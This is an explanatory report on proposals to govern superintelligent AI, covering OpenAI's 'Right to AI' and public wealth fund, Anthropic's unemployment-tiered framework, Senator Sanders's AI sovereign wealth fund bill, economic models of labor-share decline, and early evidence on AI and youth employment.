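# Policy proposals for governing superintelligent AI: public access rights and social safety nets

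## What has been proposed, and by whom?

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the most capable humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several AI companies and politicians, mostly American, have proposed ways for governments to prepare for it. Some of these proposals focus more on people's livelihoods than on AI safety. They would give the public guaranteed, affordable access to AI and compensate people whose work AI replaces with income or ownership.

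OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has proposed both public access to AI and compensation. Most of the other plans concentrate on compensation, but access and compensation can't replace each other. If a bookkeeper's employer gave her work to an AI system, access would let her use similar tools to start a business or learn another trade. It would not pay her rent in the meantime, and it would help her little if her would-be customers could use the same tools without her. A monthly payment would cover the rent but would not give her the technology that other people use to work and study.

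No publicly available system meets the definition of superintelligence in late 2026, but frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, have moved a long way toward it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 10, 2026) that AI models could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at major AI companies. He reported similar gains in biology, physics, mathematics, finance, law and translation. More computing power has reliably produced more capable models for over a decade, and Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if that pattern holds for another year or two. Because his company sells these models, his forecast calls for more caution than his description of what they already do.

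OpenAI proposes extra benefits that would start when job disruption from AI passes a set threshold, and Anthropic ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. Under either approach, compensation could start even if AI fell well short of superintelligence.

### Early proposals, 2021 to 2025

Proposals to compensate the public came before proposals to give it access to AI. In March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Altman (2021) argued that software able to think and learn would do more and more of people's work, and that power would shift from people who earn wages to people who own companies and land. He therefore wanted to tax ownership and give part of it to the public. Companies above a certain valuation would transfer shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year to an "American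 Equity Fund," and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash. The fund would pay every adult citizen a yearly sum in dollars and shares, which Altman estimated at about $13,500 after a decade. He offered the plan as a conversation starter. It did not include a right to use AI, and Altman expected people to benefit from the technology as shareholders, and as shoppers once AI had made most goods cheap.

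Two years later, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever addressed superintelligence by name in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which focused on controlling the few organizations that might build it. They proposed coordination among the leading developers, an international inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and research into making superintelligent systems safe. They proposed neither an access right nor a safety net, but they did want people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, and they wanted companies and open-source projects to remain free to build models below a certain level of capability.

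In August 2025, Chris Lehane, writing as OpenAI's head of policy, proposed a "Right to AI" under which everyone would have affordable access to a useful baseline of AI, as with electricity or clean water (Lehane, 2025, *To get AI right, it should be a right*). He said this meant free, useful tools, not "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems," and noted that most OpenAI users were already on free tiers. On that reading, the right would require little of OpenAI that it was not already doing, though Lehane also called for easy switching between AI services, which could lead an incumbent to lose customers.

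### The OpenAI paper of April 2026

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy ideas for the move toward superintelligence that combines access, compensation and safety. "Industrial policy" here means deliberate government action to shape an economy where market forces alone are not enough. The document is 13 pages long, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East in *OpenAI Calls for New Industrial Policy as Superintelligence Era Approaches*. Superintelligence did not yet exist when the document was released, as Bloomberg Law noted in *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026).

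The magazine editor Nathan Gardels reproduced much of the paper's argument. As Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes it, OpenAI compares the coming transition to industrialization, which Americans met in the Progressive Era and the New Deal with labor protections, safety standards, social safety nets and wider schooling. OpenAI expects superintelligence to demand something more ambitious still, and it sets out three principles for the response:

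- **Share prosperity broadly.** Living standards should rise for everyone, through lower costs, better health and education, and more security.
- **Mitigate risks.** New institutions and technical safeguards should guard against economic disruption, misuse of AI in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and loss of control over the systems themselves.
- **Democratize access and agency.** People everywhere should be able to use AI in ways that give them real influence at work, in markets and in politics.

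OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, an issue of the company's newsletter, lists 20 ideas that fall under these principles, with a one-line description of each. Eleven are under the heading "Building an Open Economy" and nine under "Building a Resilient Society."

Most of the eleven economic ideas are easy to classify as access or compensation from their descriptions, although OpenAI does not sort them this way. The Right to AI is the clearest example of access. Shared tools and financing for workers who start AI-powered businesses also fall under access, as do AI-enabled research laboratories spread across the country. Faster expansion of the electricity grid belongs there less directly, because people need electricity to use AI.

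OpenAI's compensation proposals include a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public services. They also include adaptive safety nets, which are benefits that expand automatically when a chosen measure of job disruption passes a threshold and shrink when it falls back. "Efficiency dividends" would turn productivity gains from AI into higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours. Portable benefits would let workers keep their health cover and pensions when they change jobs. Shifting taxes toward capital would help pay for public programs as income from work changes.

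Two ideas fit neither category well. One would give workers a formal say in how their employers use AI, and the other would expand jobs in care, education and community services. Both are meant to keep work worth having, whereas the compensation ideas are mostly preparation for its loss.

The nine ideas for a "resilient society" concern safety and oversight, and they clearly build on the 2023 statement. They include audits of frontier models, response plans for dangerous systems, a system for reporting failures, legal limits on how governments use AI, and an international network of AI institutes. They also limit access. OpenAI writes that "some systems may need to be controlled for safety" and that taking part in the AI economy should not depend on having the most powerful models, so the paper's "Right to AI" is not a right to superintelligence.

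OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and says they are not a final set of recommendations. It invited comments by email, offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and announced a workshop in Washington. By June 9 it had received more than 400 responses, had closed the inbox and was choosing grant recipients. OpenAI is running this consultation without Congress and has a large stake in the result.

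The proposals also vary in how much government involvement they require. Tech Policy Press observed that the section on AI-first entrepreneurs states no role for state or federal authorities. The wealth fund would need government involvement, but Gardels notes that OpenAI left open where the money to "seed" it would come from. The 2.5% annual levy Altman proposed in 2021 could be one source. The 2026 paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out the initial funding together.

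### Anthropic, Sanders and the White House

Anthropic published its Economic Policy Framework alongside Amodei's essay in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the Anthropic page that introduces both, describes a US response in three steps based on the unemployment rate. At roughly 5%, Anthropic would open capital accounts (investment accounts that government or companies pay into on a person's behalf) to more people and allow the accounts to hold more kinds of assets. It would also add wage insurance, which temporarily replaces part of the pay that displaced workers lose when they take lower-paid jobs. At 10%, it would prioritize larger unemployment benefits. At unprecedented levels beyond that, it suggests new taxes and possibly a basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without a means test or work requirement.

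Anthropic says it is less certain of the right answers for this last scenario, which is the closest to what superintelligence might bring and the one that most needs new policy. The company has committed $350 million of its own money, with $200 million for trials and evaluations of public policies and $150 million for a fellowship program that places early-career people in American communities, but none of it funds a standing benefit.

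Anthropic's Amodei proposes that any person or organization facing adverse government action, such as a lawsuit or a regulatory penalty, should have AI at least as capable as whatever the government may use in that case. This is much narrower than OpenAI's proposed right of access, which would give everyone a baseline, but it is stronger in one respect because it would guarantee parity with the government.

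The proposal that has gone furthest in the legislative process is a plan for public ownership from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont. He announced it on June 2, 2026, and introduced it in the Senate on June 18 as S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). According to Roll Call (2026), AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in stock, which would give the government a 50% share in them. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that the fund could begin by paying more than $1,000 to everyone in America. An independent commission would vote the public's shares and could block company decisions that it judged harmful.

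Roll Call thought the bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

President Trump took up part of the same idea within days of Sanders's announcement, telling reporters on June 5 that the government might take equity stakes in AI companies and make the public partners "in this revolution." Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reported that Altman had pitched a government stake to administration officials well before Sanders went public, and had since spoken with Sanders as well. The two politicians' plans differ, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Sanders would compel companies to hand over stock for a fund that distributes gains to the public, while Trump was discussing voluntary stakes that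 give the government a direct cut.

In early July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares and hoped other AI companies would do the same. NBC Palm Springs, in *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), valued the 5% at $42.6 billion, less than a hundredth of the fund that Sanders's office projected.

Accounts differ on how far the talks had gone. The Decoder, in *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, described more than a year of negotiations but no terms. In Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), a source called the conversations very preliminary. Both accounts can be true, since Altman first floated the idea in 2025 and nobody had yet written it down as a deal. Axios added that an agreement would probably need an act of Congress, because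 the government bought its stake in the chipmaker Intel under an existing semiconductor subsidy law, and no such law covers AI companies.

The rest of the industry had not joined in either. Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would take part, and PYMNTS reported on July 6 in *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company. In October, Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026), a newsletter essay opposing the whole approach, still described the AI wealth fund as an idea that was "circulating."

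Of the main proposals, only the Sanders bill exists as legislation, and neither of the access proposals has got beyond a statement of principle.

| Proposal | Author | Aim | Instrument | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to AI | OpenAI | Access | Affordable, widely available AI, with training | Idea for discussion |
| AI advice in disputes with government | Amodei | Access | AI as capable as the government's own | Idea in an essay |
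| American Equity Fund | Altman | Compensation | Yearly 2.5% tax on large companies and on land | Idea in an essay |
| Adaptive safety nets | OpenAI | Compensation | Cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically | Idea for discussion |
| Public Wealth Fund | OpenAI | Compensation | National investment fund with payments to citizens | Idea for discussion |
| Economic Policy Framework | Anthropic | Compensation | Support in three steps, by unemployment rate | Company recommendations, with $350 million for research and fellowships |
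| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders's office | Compensation and control | One-time 50% tax, payable in stock | Senate bill S. 4825 |
| Federal stakes in AI companies | Trump administration and OpenAI | Compensation | Voluntary transfer of shares, reportedly 5% | Preliminary talks, no terms |

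## Why might superintelligence leave most people poorer without new policy?

The compensation plans, like Altman's 2021 essay, are based on the forecast that AI will move income from workers to owners. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) similarly warns that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor." Economists measure such a shift with the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, which is about 60% in the United States. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which includes buildings, machines, software and shares in companies.

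The argument has five steps:

1. AI comes to do many tasks for less than a worker's wage.
2. New tasks for people do not appear fast enough to replace the ones they lose.
3. The labor share therefore falls.
4. A minority of households own most of the capital.
5. Growth therefore bypasses people who live on wages.

A lower labor share would also shrink payroll-tax revenue and might cost workers political power, but the argument about living standards needs neither.

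### How workers can lose while the economy grows

A falling labor share does not make workers poorer by itself, because the economy may grow faster than their share of it shrinks. Suppose that output is 100 and workers receive 60% of it. AI then doubles output to 200. What happens to workers depends on how far their share falls:

| Case | Output | Labor share | Labor income | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
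| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Moderate fall | 200 | 40% | 80 | 120 |
| Break-even | 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 |
| Steep fall | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |

The break-even share is the old share divided by the multiple by which output grows, here 60% divided by two, or 30%. If output tripled, workers would break even at 20%.

If labor's share of income falls moderately, workers' income rises by a third while owners' income triples, so workers are better off but further behind. They become poorer only if that share falls below 30%. These figures are totals, so a bookkeeper who loses her job to AI can be poorer even if raises for electricians increase workers' combined income.

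### Objections to each step

A firm that wants to save money will hand a task to AI only if AI costs less than a worker's time. AI is getting cheaper. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reported that businesses were paying about $0.68 per million tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies bill), 41% less than in March. But cheaper AI changes little until companies reorganize around it. In the same data, from the business-spending company Ramp, 56.1% of businesses had adopted AI by August, only 0.4 percentage points more than a month earlier. Ramp's economist believes that, apart from coding agents, AI companies haven't yet built a product that makes most office workers much more productive. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that companies will hand much of their work to AI in the next few years. It is a weaker reason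 to doubt that they would do so with superintelligence, because a company that didn't use systems better than its staff at nearly everything would have to compete with companies that did.

The main argument against the second step is that earlier technologies destroyed many jobs, yet most adults still work because those technologies also gave people new things to do. However, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that new tasks in the US roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 but replaced only about half of them from 1987 to 2017.

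AI could also break the pattern altogether. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that new jobs recombine old basic abilities. "Prompt engineering," the job of writing instructions for AI, was new, but it consists of defining a goal, drafting text, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. If AI can do all the basic tasks, it can do a new job as soon as someone invents it. This argument applies only once AI can do nearly everything. Until then, people can move to physical work or to jobs that the public wants humans to do.

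Some economists doubt that workers would lose even if the labor share fell. They argue that companies can build more machines, and that competition between the owners should push the return on machines back to its usual level, so the gains would end up in wages. Korinek and Jones's team accept this for the long run, as long as some work remains for people. But data centers and power plants take years to build, and the supply of land is fixed. In the meantime, owners of scarce capital can charge more for it, which lowers wages.

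The fourth step is the least disputed as a description, since the richest tenth of American households own most of the stock market. Many workers hold shares through pensions, but few hold enough to replace a salary. In the harshest scenario in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), all the extra income goes to capital owners in the top fifth of the population. The fourth step is also the easiest to change by law. If every household owned capital in proportion to its wages, people's gains as shareholders would offset their lost wages. The plans for public funds and capital accounts are based on this reasoning.

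The worked example already accounts for the objection that AI could make goods so cheap that a smaller paycheck would buy more. It counts output in goods and services rather than dollars, and 40 units is still less than 60. Cheap software also would not make land cheap. A better objection is that AI may help less-educated workers most. Dynan and colleagues note research suggesting that AI could narrow the productivity gap between workers with more and less schooling. That would reduce inequality among workers, but it would not stop income from moving to capital.

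### What makes wages collapse

In 2024, Korinek and Suh turned the argument into a mathematical model of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform all tasks that humans can. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot. In the model, the limit of what machines can do moves up this ranking at a steady exponential pace. People can do any of the tasks, but they compete with machines for those below the limit.

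Automation raises wages at first. Finished products need all the tasks, so abundant machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. But each newly automated task also crowds workers into fewer human-only tasks. Eventually some people have to do work that machines can do as well, and then employers will pay a person no more than the equivalent machine earns. This happens once the automated fraction of tasks reaches

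K / (K + L)

where K is the quantity of capital and L the quantity of labor, in units that do the same amount of work. If the two are equal, the tipping point comes when machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labor, it comes at 10/11, or about 91%. In one example with that much capital, wages climb until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then drop by about 85%. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe.

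More investment moves the tipping point further away, so the outcome depends on a race between automation and the building of new capital. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of it:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and never finish. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages nearly keep up.
- **Baseline AGI.** Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. Output goes on to grow by 18% a year.
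- **Aggressive AGI.** Full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- **A bout of automation.** Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there is no limit, wages can still collapse when automation outpaces investment. Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed input such as minerals to their model, with a tenth of total income going to its owners, wages peaked after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario.

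They also found that society could keep wages up by reserving enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, or by slowing automation, which would mean giving up some of the extra output.

Superintelligence is usually defined as covering intellectual tasks, so the two AGI scenarios would also require robots that could do physical tasks. Without such robots, the temporary collapse in the fourth simulation is the closer match, and temporary support might be enough.

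The main version of the model also has a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital. A wage collapse does not make that household poor, because the household also collects the profits. The model gives a reason to expect wages to collapse, but the poverty comes from unequal ownership of capital, which Korinek and Suh did not include.

### The case for modest effects

The best-known low estimate, also from 2024, comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* by MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He added up the cost savings from AI task by task, weighting each by the task's share of the economy, so making a task 30% cheaper adds only 0.3% to productivity if the task accounts for 1% of spending. Korinek, Jones and colleagues put his estimate slightly below a 1.6% gain in GDP. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, still expects a similarly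 small effect. According to Dynan and colleagues, it expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in most of the private economy over the coming decade.

AI has changed much faster than the economy since Acemoglu made his estimate. His method depends on the range of tasks AI can do and how much it saves on each, and both have grown, most visibly in programming. When businesses build Claude into their own software, about three quarters of the use looks like full delegation rather than assistance. His inputs are therefore out of date as a guide to 2030, but his conclusion has held up better so far because AI still does little of the economy's total work. Korinek and Jones's team estimates that in mid-2026 AI affected tasks making up 14% of work and handled about a tenth of the instances of those tasks, or 1.4% of all work.

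The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason for the delay. They see AI as a "normal technology" that will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organizations change slowly whatever the technology can do. Research cited by Dynan and colleagues offers some support, showing that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, through several waves of major inventions.

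The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas direct their criticism at forecasts of explosive growth. Becoming ten times richer in 15 years, they calculate, would take growth of 16.6% a year and make the world 100 times richer in 30. As Nolan reports, Moll thinks this would require five things to go right:

- Automation would have to spread faster than ever before.
- People would have to keep spending on whatever AI made cheap.
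- There would have to be enough demand for all the new output.
- No major AI-related cyber incident could derail trust and investment.
- AI would have to start improving itself through automated research.

Moll's list is a good argument against a boom, but wages can fall even without one, and there would then be less new wealth to compensate workers.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, Anthropic published a model that puts the low and high forecasts on one scale. Korinek, who now works at Anthropic, is its lead author, so the two models are not independent. Anthropic also sells AI systems.

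The model divides US workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of them, and all others. Its main inputs are the share of tasks that AI can affect, how often people use it for them, how much it saves each time, how often it replaces a worker rather than assisting one, and how many new tasks it creates. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of the economy's tasks and people use it 60% of the time, so it performs 30% of all work. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. For the start of 2030 they report:

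| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Cognitive workers' wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
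| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the model's extreme scenario, output rises by 32.4%, but workers' total pay barely changes because the labor share falls to 45.2%, just below the roughly 45.3% at which they would break even. Practically all of the growth goes to capital. Among workers, cognitive occupations lose 31% of their total pay and other occupations gain nearly the same amount.

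Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, could make up for cognitive workers' losses and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They add that no society has made transfers on that scale in response to technological change.

A government could more easily afford to compensate workers after a superintelligence boom than in the worst case, which involves weaker AI. Suppose that AI spreads as in the substantial scenario but mostly replaces workers, creates no new tasks for them, and arrives when capital is hard to expand. GDP then rises by 7.2%, but labor income falls, and making up cognitive workers' losses would use 84% of the GDP gain.

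The results are sensitive to how quickly companies can add capital, which nobody has measured well for AI. In the extreme scenario, average wages end up 9.7% higher than without AI under the main assumption, 30.1% higher if capital is unlimited at its usual price, and 9.2% lower if it is very scarce. The labor share falls in all three cases.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the model, lists policy responses, business cycles, financial disruption and catastrophic risks among the model's omissions. The model also doesn't include highly capable robots, which could take away the large raises in manual work, or weak demand. If laid-off workers stopped spending, businesses would lose sales and might cut more jobs, so the model's unemployment figures could be too low.

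Economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about the range of scenarios. Some considered the extreme one a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated what the data showed. Some questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used data from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. The paper sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks AI could do and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

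They found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs is now 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs, compared with 15% below a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mainly because firms hired fewer of them, rather than dismissing them, and base pay has hardly changed.

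Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. AI plausibly caused part of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

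France shows a similar change in hiring. According to the Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment at other firms. People who already have jobs are keeping them, and the drop in hiring hurts those looking for their first.

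The Canadian evidence points less clearly to AI. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* summarizes research by Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette of Statistics Canada, who found that employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people under 30 and for those without a bachelor's degree, but AI is an unlikely explanation for the second group because it mainly affects office work.

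Official summaries are also cautious. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reported "no evidence of widespread labor market disruptions attributable to AI" as of July, though the brief is about investment and gives the subject only one sentence. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and companies' use of AI remains modest.

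Employment figures are also an incomplete test of the argument, which is about income. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, capital income rises by nearly a fifth while unemployment reaches only 4.6%. Even the extreme scenario looks much like the other two until after 2027, so a calm job market in 2026 would be expected under all three. Korinek thinks the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), although an unrelated economic shock could hide the early signs.

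## What would a right to AI give people?

OpenAI proposes a right to AI because, if people come to need AI to work, study and deal with officials, those who can't afford it or don't know how to use it will fall behind. This would happen even to people who don't lose jobs or wages to automation.

### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI's April 2026 paper compares access to AI with earlier "mass efforts to increase global literacy" and with the work of bringing electricity and the internet to remote places. *Welcome to the Machine* (Crews 2026), a hostile review for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, quotes the passage. Baseline access would be free or low-cost and come with training, and OpenAI singles out schools, libraries and underserved communities for help.

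Lehane had already summarized the right under six headings in 2025: compute, public benefit, choice, literacy, improvement and safety. "Improvement" is the most demanding because it requires the free tools to get better as the technology does.

OpenAI's later paper *The Participation Economy*, addressed to G20 ministers in September 2026, is more ambitious. It proposes that governments put AI agents "within reach of every person" through schools, libraries and job programs. An agent is an AI system that takes a goal, works out the steps and uses software tools to carry them out. OpenAI wants people to gain "practical capacity, not occasional exposure," which goes well beyond access to a free chatbot.

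A right normally means that somebody owes something to somebody else. An American electric utility generally has to connect customers in its area, and a state commission reviews its rates and hears complaints. OpenAI has not said who would have a comparable duty. It is unclear whether closing ChatGPT's free tier would violate anyone's right, whether the government would then have to provide a replacement, or where former users could complain.

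Internet access, another of OpenAI's comparisons, shows why a legal claim matters. From the end of 2021, the federal Affordable Connectivity Program took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of most participating households. About 23 million households participated at its peak. The money ran out in 2024, Congress did not renew it, and the households had no legal claim to the discount.

OpenAI has not said how much AI the baseline would include. A government could define it as a list of tasks, such as explaining a lease or drafting a letter. That would soon be very cheap to provide, but it would leave people with an outdated tool. Alternatively, the government could require the free model to stay within a set period, such as a year, of the best one on sale. The free model would then improve as AI advances, but nobody can forecast the cost, and safety limits on the strongest models might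 conflict with this requirement.

### Four ideas with similar names

People use "right to AI" and similar phrases for at least four different policies. Suppose the bookkeeper who lost her job to an AI system lives in Montana. She might have any of four problems.

A person who can't afford an AI subscription needs a right to be provided with AI, which obliges someone else to supply it or pay for it. OpenAI proposes a right of this kind but doesn't specify who would have that obligation.

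In the second, she owns a powerful computer and runs an open-weight model on it, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Her city then bans such models. She needs a right to compute, which is a legal limit on how far the government can restrict owning or using computing resources. The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) allows the government to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." That is close to the strictest test that American courts apply to laws limiting fundamental rights, so a Montana city would need a very good reason for such a ban.

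The Montana Legislature's *Legislative findings* (2025) derives this right from the state constitution's protections for property and free expression. The right doesn't entitle anyone to a computer or stop a private company from closing a customer's account. The act also imposes some regulation. According to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*, the governor signed the bill on April 16, 2025, and it includes a shutdown requirement for critical infrastructure under AI control.

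In the third case, the bookkeeper has no use for AI but needs money. Universal basic compute would give her a share of AI computing capacity to use, sell or donate. Altman raised the idea on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. According to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he wondered whether everybody might get "a slice of GPT-7's compute," which they could resell or give to cancer researchers. He added that they would own part of the productivity. TechSpot noted that he gave no further details.

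The share's value depends on the missing detail of whether it is a fixed allowance or a percentage of all AI capacity. In 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. If the bookkeeper had held a fixed monthly allowance of Luna that sold for $100 before the cut, it would have sold for about $20 afterward. She could still have used it for the same work, but if she lived on selling it, she would have lost four fifths of her income. A fixed percentage of all AI capacity would keep its value better, because it would grow as companies built more data centers. It would also be much more like owning shares in an AI company than having a subscription.

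OpenAI has since used the phrase with a weaker meaning. It wrote that every individual, business and country needs ways of accessing "their own slice of compute," and offered ChatGPT's free tier as part of the answer, though free users can't sell or donate their unused messages.

The fourth problem is that the company supplying the bookkeeper's AI could triple its price or withdraw the model she has built her business on. A subsidy, such as a ChatGPT subscription bought by the government, would leave her dependent on the supplier's decisions. Public AI might avoid this, because the public would fund and control the models or the computers, and could keep a service running after a private company had dropped it.

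California has taken a small step toward public AI with CalCompute, a proposed public cloud computing cluster. The state's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, calls for a consortium to design the cluster and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. OpenAI opposed an earlier bill that included CalCompute, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 provides no money for chips, and even the planning depends on a separate appropriation. CalCompute therefore has no users yet and no running costs to compare with the cost of a subscription. It would at first serve researchers and small companies, who need computing power to develop models, rather than most residents, who need a finished product.

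### A right to shape AI

Some academics use "right to AI" to mean something that none of these four policies would provide. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for a leading machine-learning conference, defines it as a right of individuals and communities to "shape, critique, and govern" the AI systems that affect them. They borrow from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued in 1968 that residents should help make their city and not merely live in what planners built.

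Mushkani and colleagues give four reasons for a right to AI. AI already influences who gets loans and university places, and in a democracy people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Models that learn from large datasets can miss the values of minorities. A few companies that control what AI tells people could narrow what a society thinks about. Finally, the public produced much of the data that models learn from, so Mushkani and colleagues want communities to own and manage it collectively.

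They then rank arrangements by how much power the public has:

| Tier | What the public can do |
|---|---|
| Consumer-based | Use AI services and fill in feedback forms |
| Led by private organizations | Give feedback that a company may act on |
| Government-controlled | Rely on regulation and take part in public consultations |
| Citizen-controlled | Own training data through local trusts and oversee AI through citizen assemblies |

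OpenAI's Right to AI belongs in the bottom tier, which Mushkani and colleagues label the "minimal" right. The company's plan as a whole goes a little further, since its 20 ideas separately include "mechanisms for public input" into the design of AI systems. But that input reaches only the second tier if the company remains free to ignore it.

The evidence that citizens can do more comes from nine participatory projects. In the most encouraging one, donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organizations together designed an algorithm for distributing donations. When researchers ran it on past data, it sent more donations to organizations in poorer areas than the staff had. In another, speakers of African languages built translation datasets for more than 30 languages, though outside parties later turned some of that community work into commercial products.

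These were mostly small projects with a well-defined task, and Mushkani and colleagues concede that many of them shared knowledge more than power. Setting the goals of a model that hundreds of millions of people use would be much harder. Critics of local control also worry that citizens' bodies would lack expertise or favor their own neighborhoods. Mushkani and colleagues reply that communities could set the aims and leave technical limits to specialists, as in medicine or aviation. That seems workable for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but it doesn't settle which community would decide for a frontier model. The paper also leaves the question of who pays to future research.

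### What governments have offered so far

Malta has gone furthest toward giving a whole population paid AI. Under a deal that OpenAI (2026) announced on May 16, people who complete a free online course get a year of ChatGPT Plus, the cheaper of the two paid versions discussed here. They can choose Microsoft's Copilot instead. The program, *AI for All*, is open to citizens and residents with an active electronic identity account, according to the government's page, and the minimum age is 14, according to NDTV. BusinessNow reports that the course takes about two hours and covers the basics of AI and its uses in everyday life and learning.

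In the first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people started the course and 15,839 finished it. By early November, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to figures the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, gave parliament (reported in Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*). NDTV puts Malta's population at about 574,250, so the number who finished equals roughly 5.6% of it. The rate among eligible people is somewhat different, because the population includes young children and the program also admits Maltese citizens abroad. Completions have slowed from more than 2,000 a week at the start to around 1,000 a week since.

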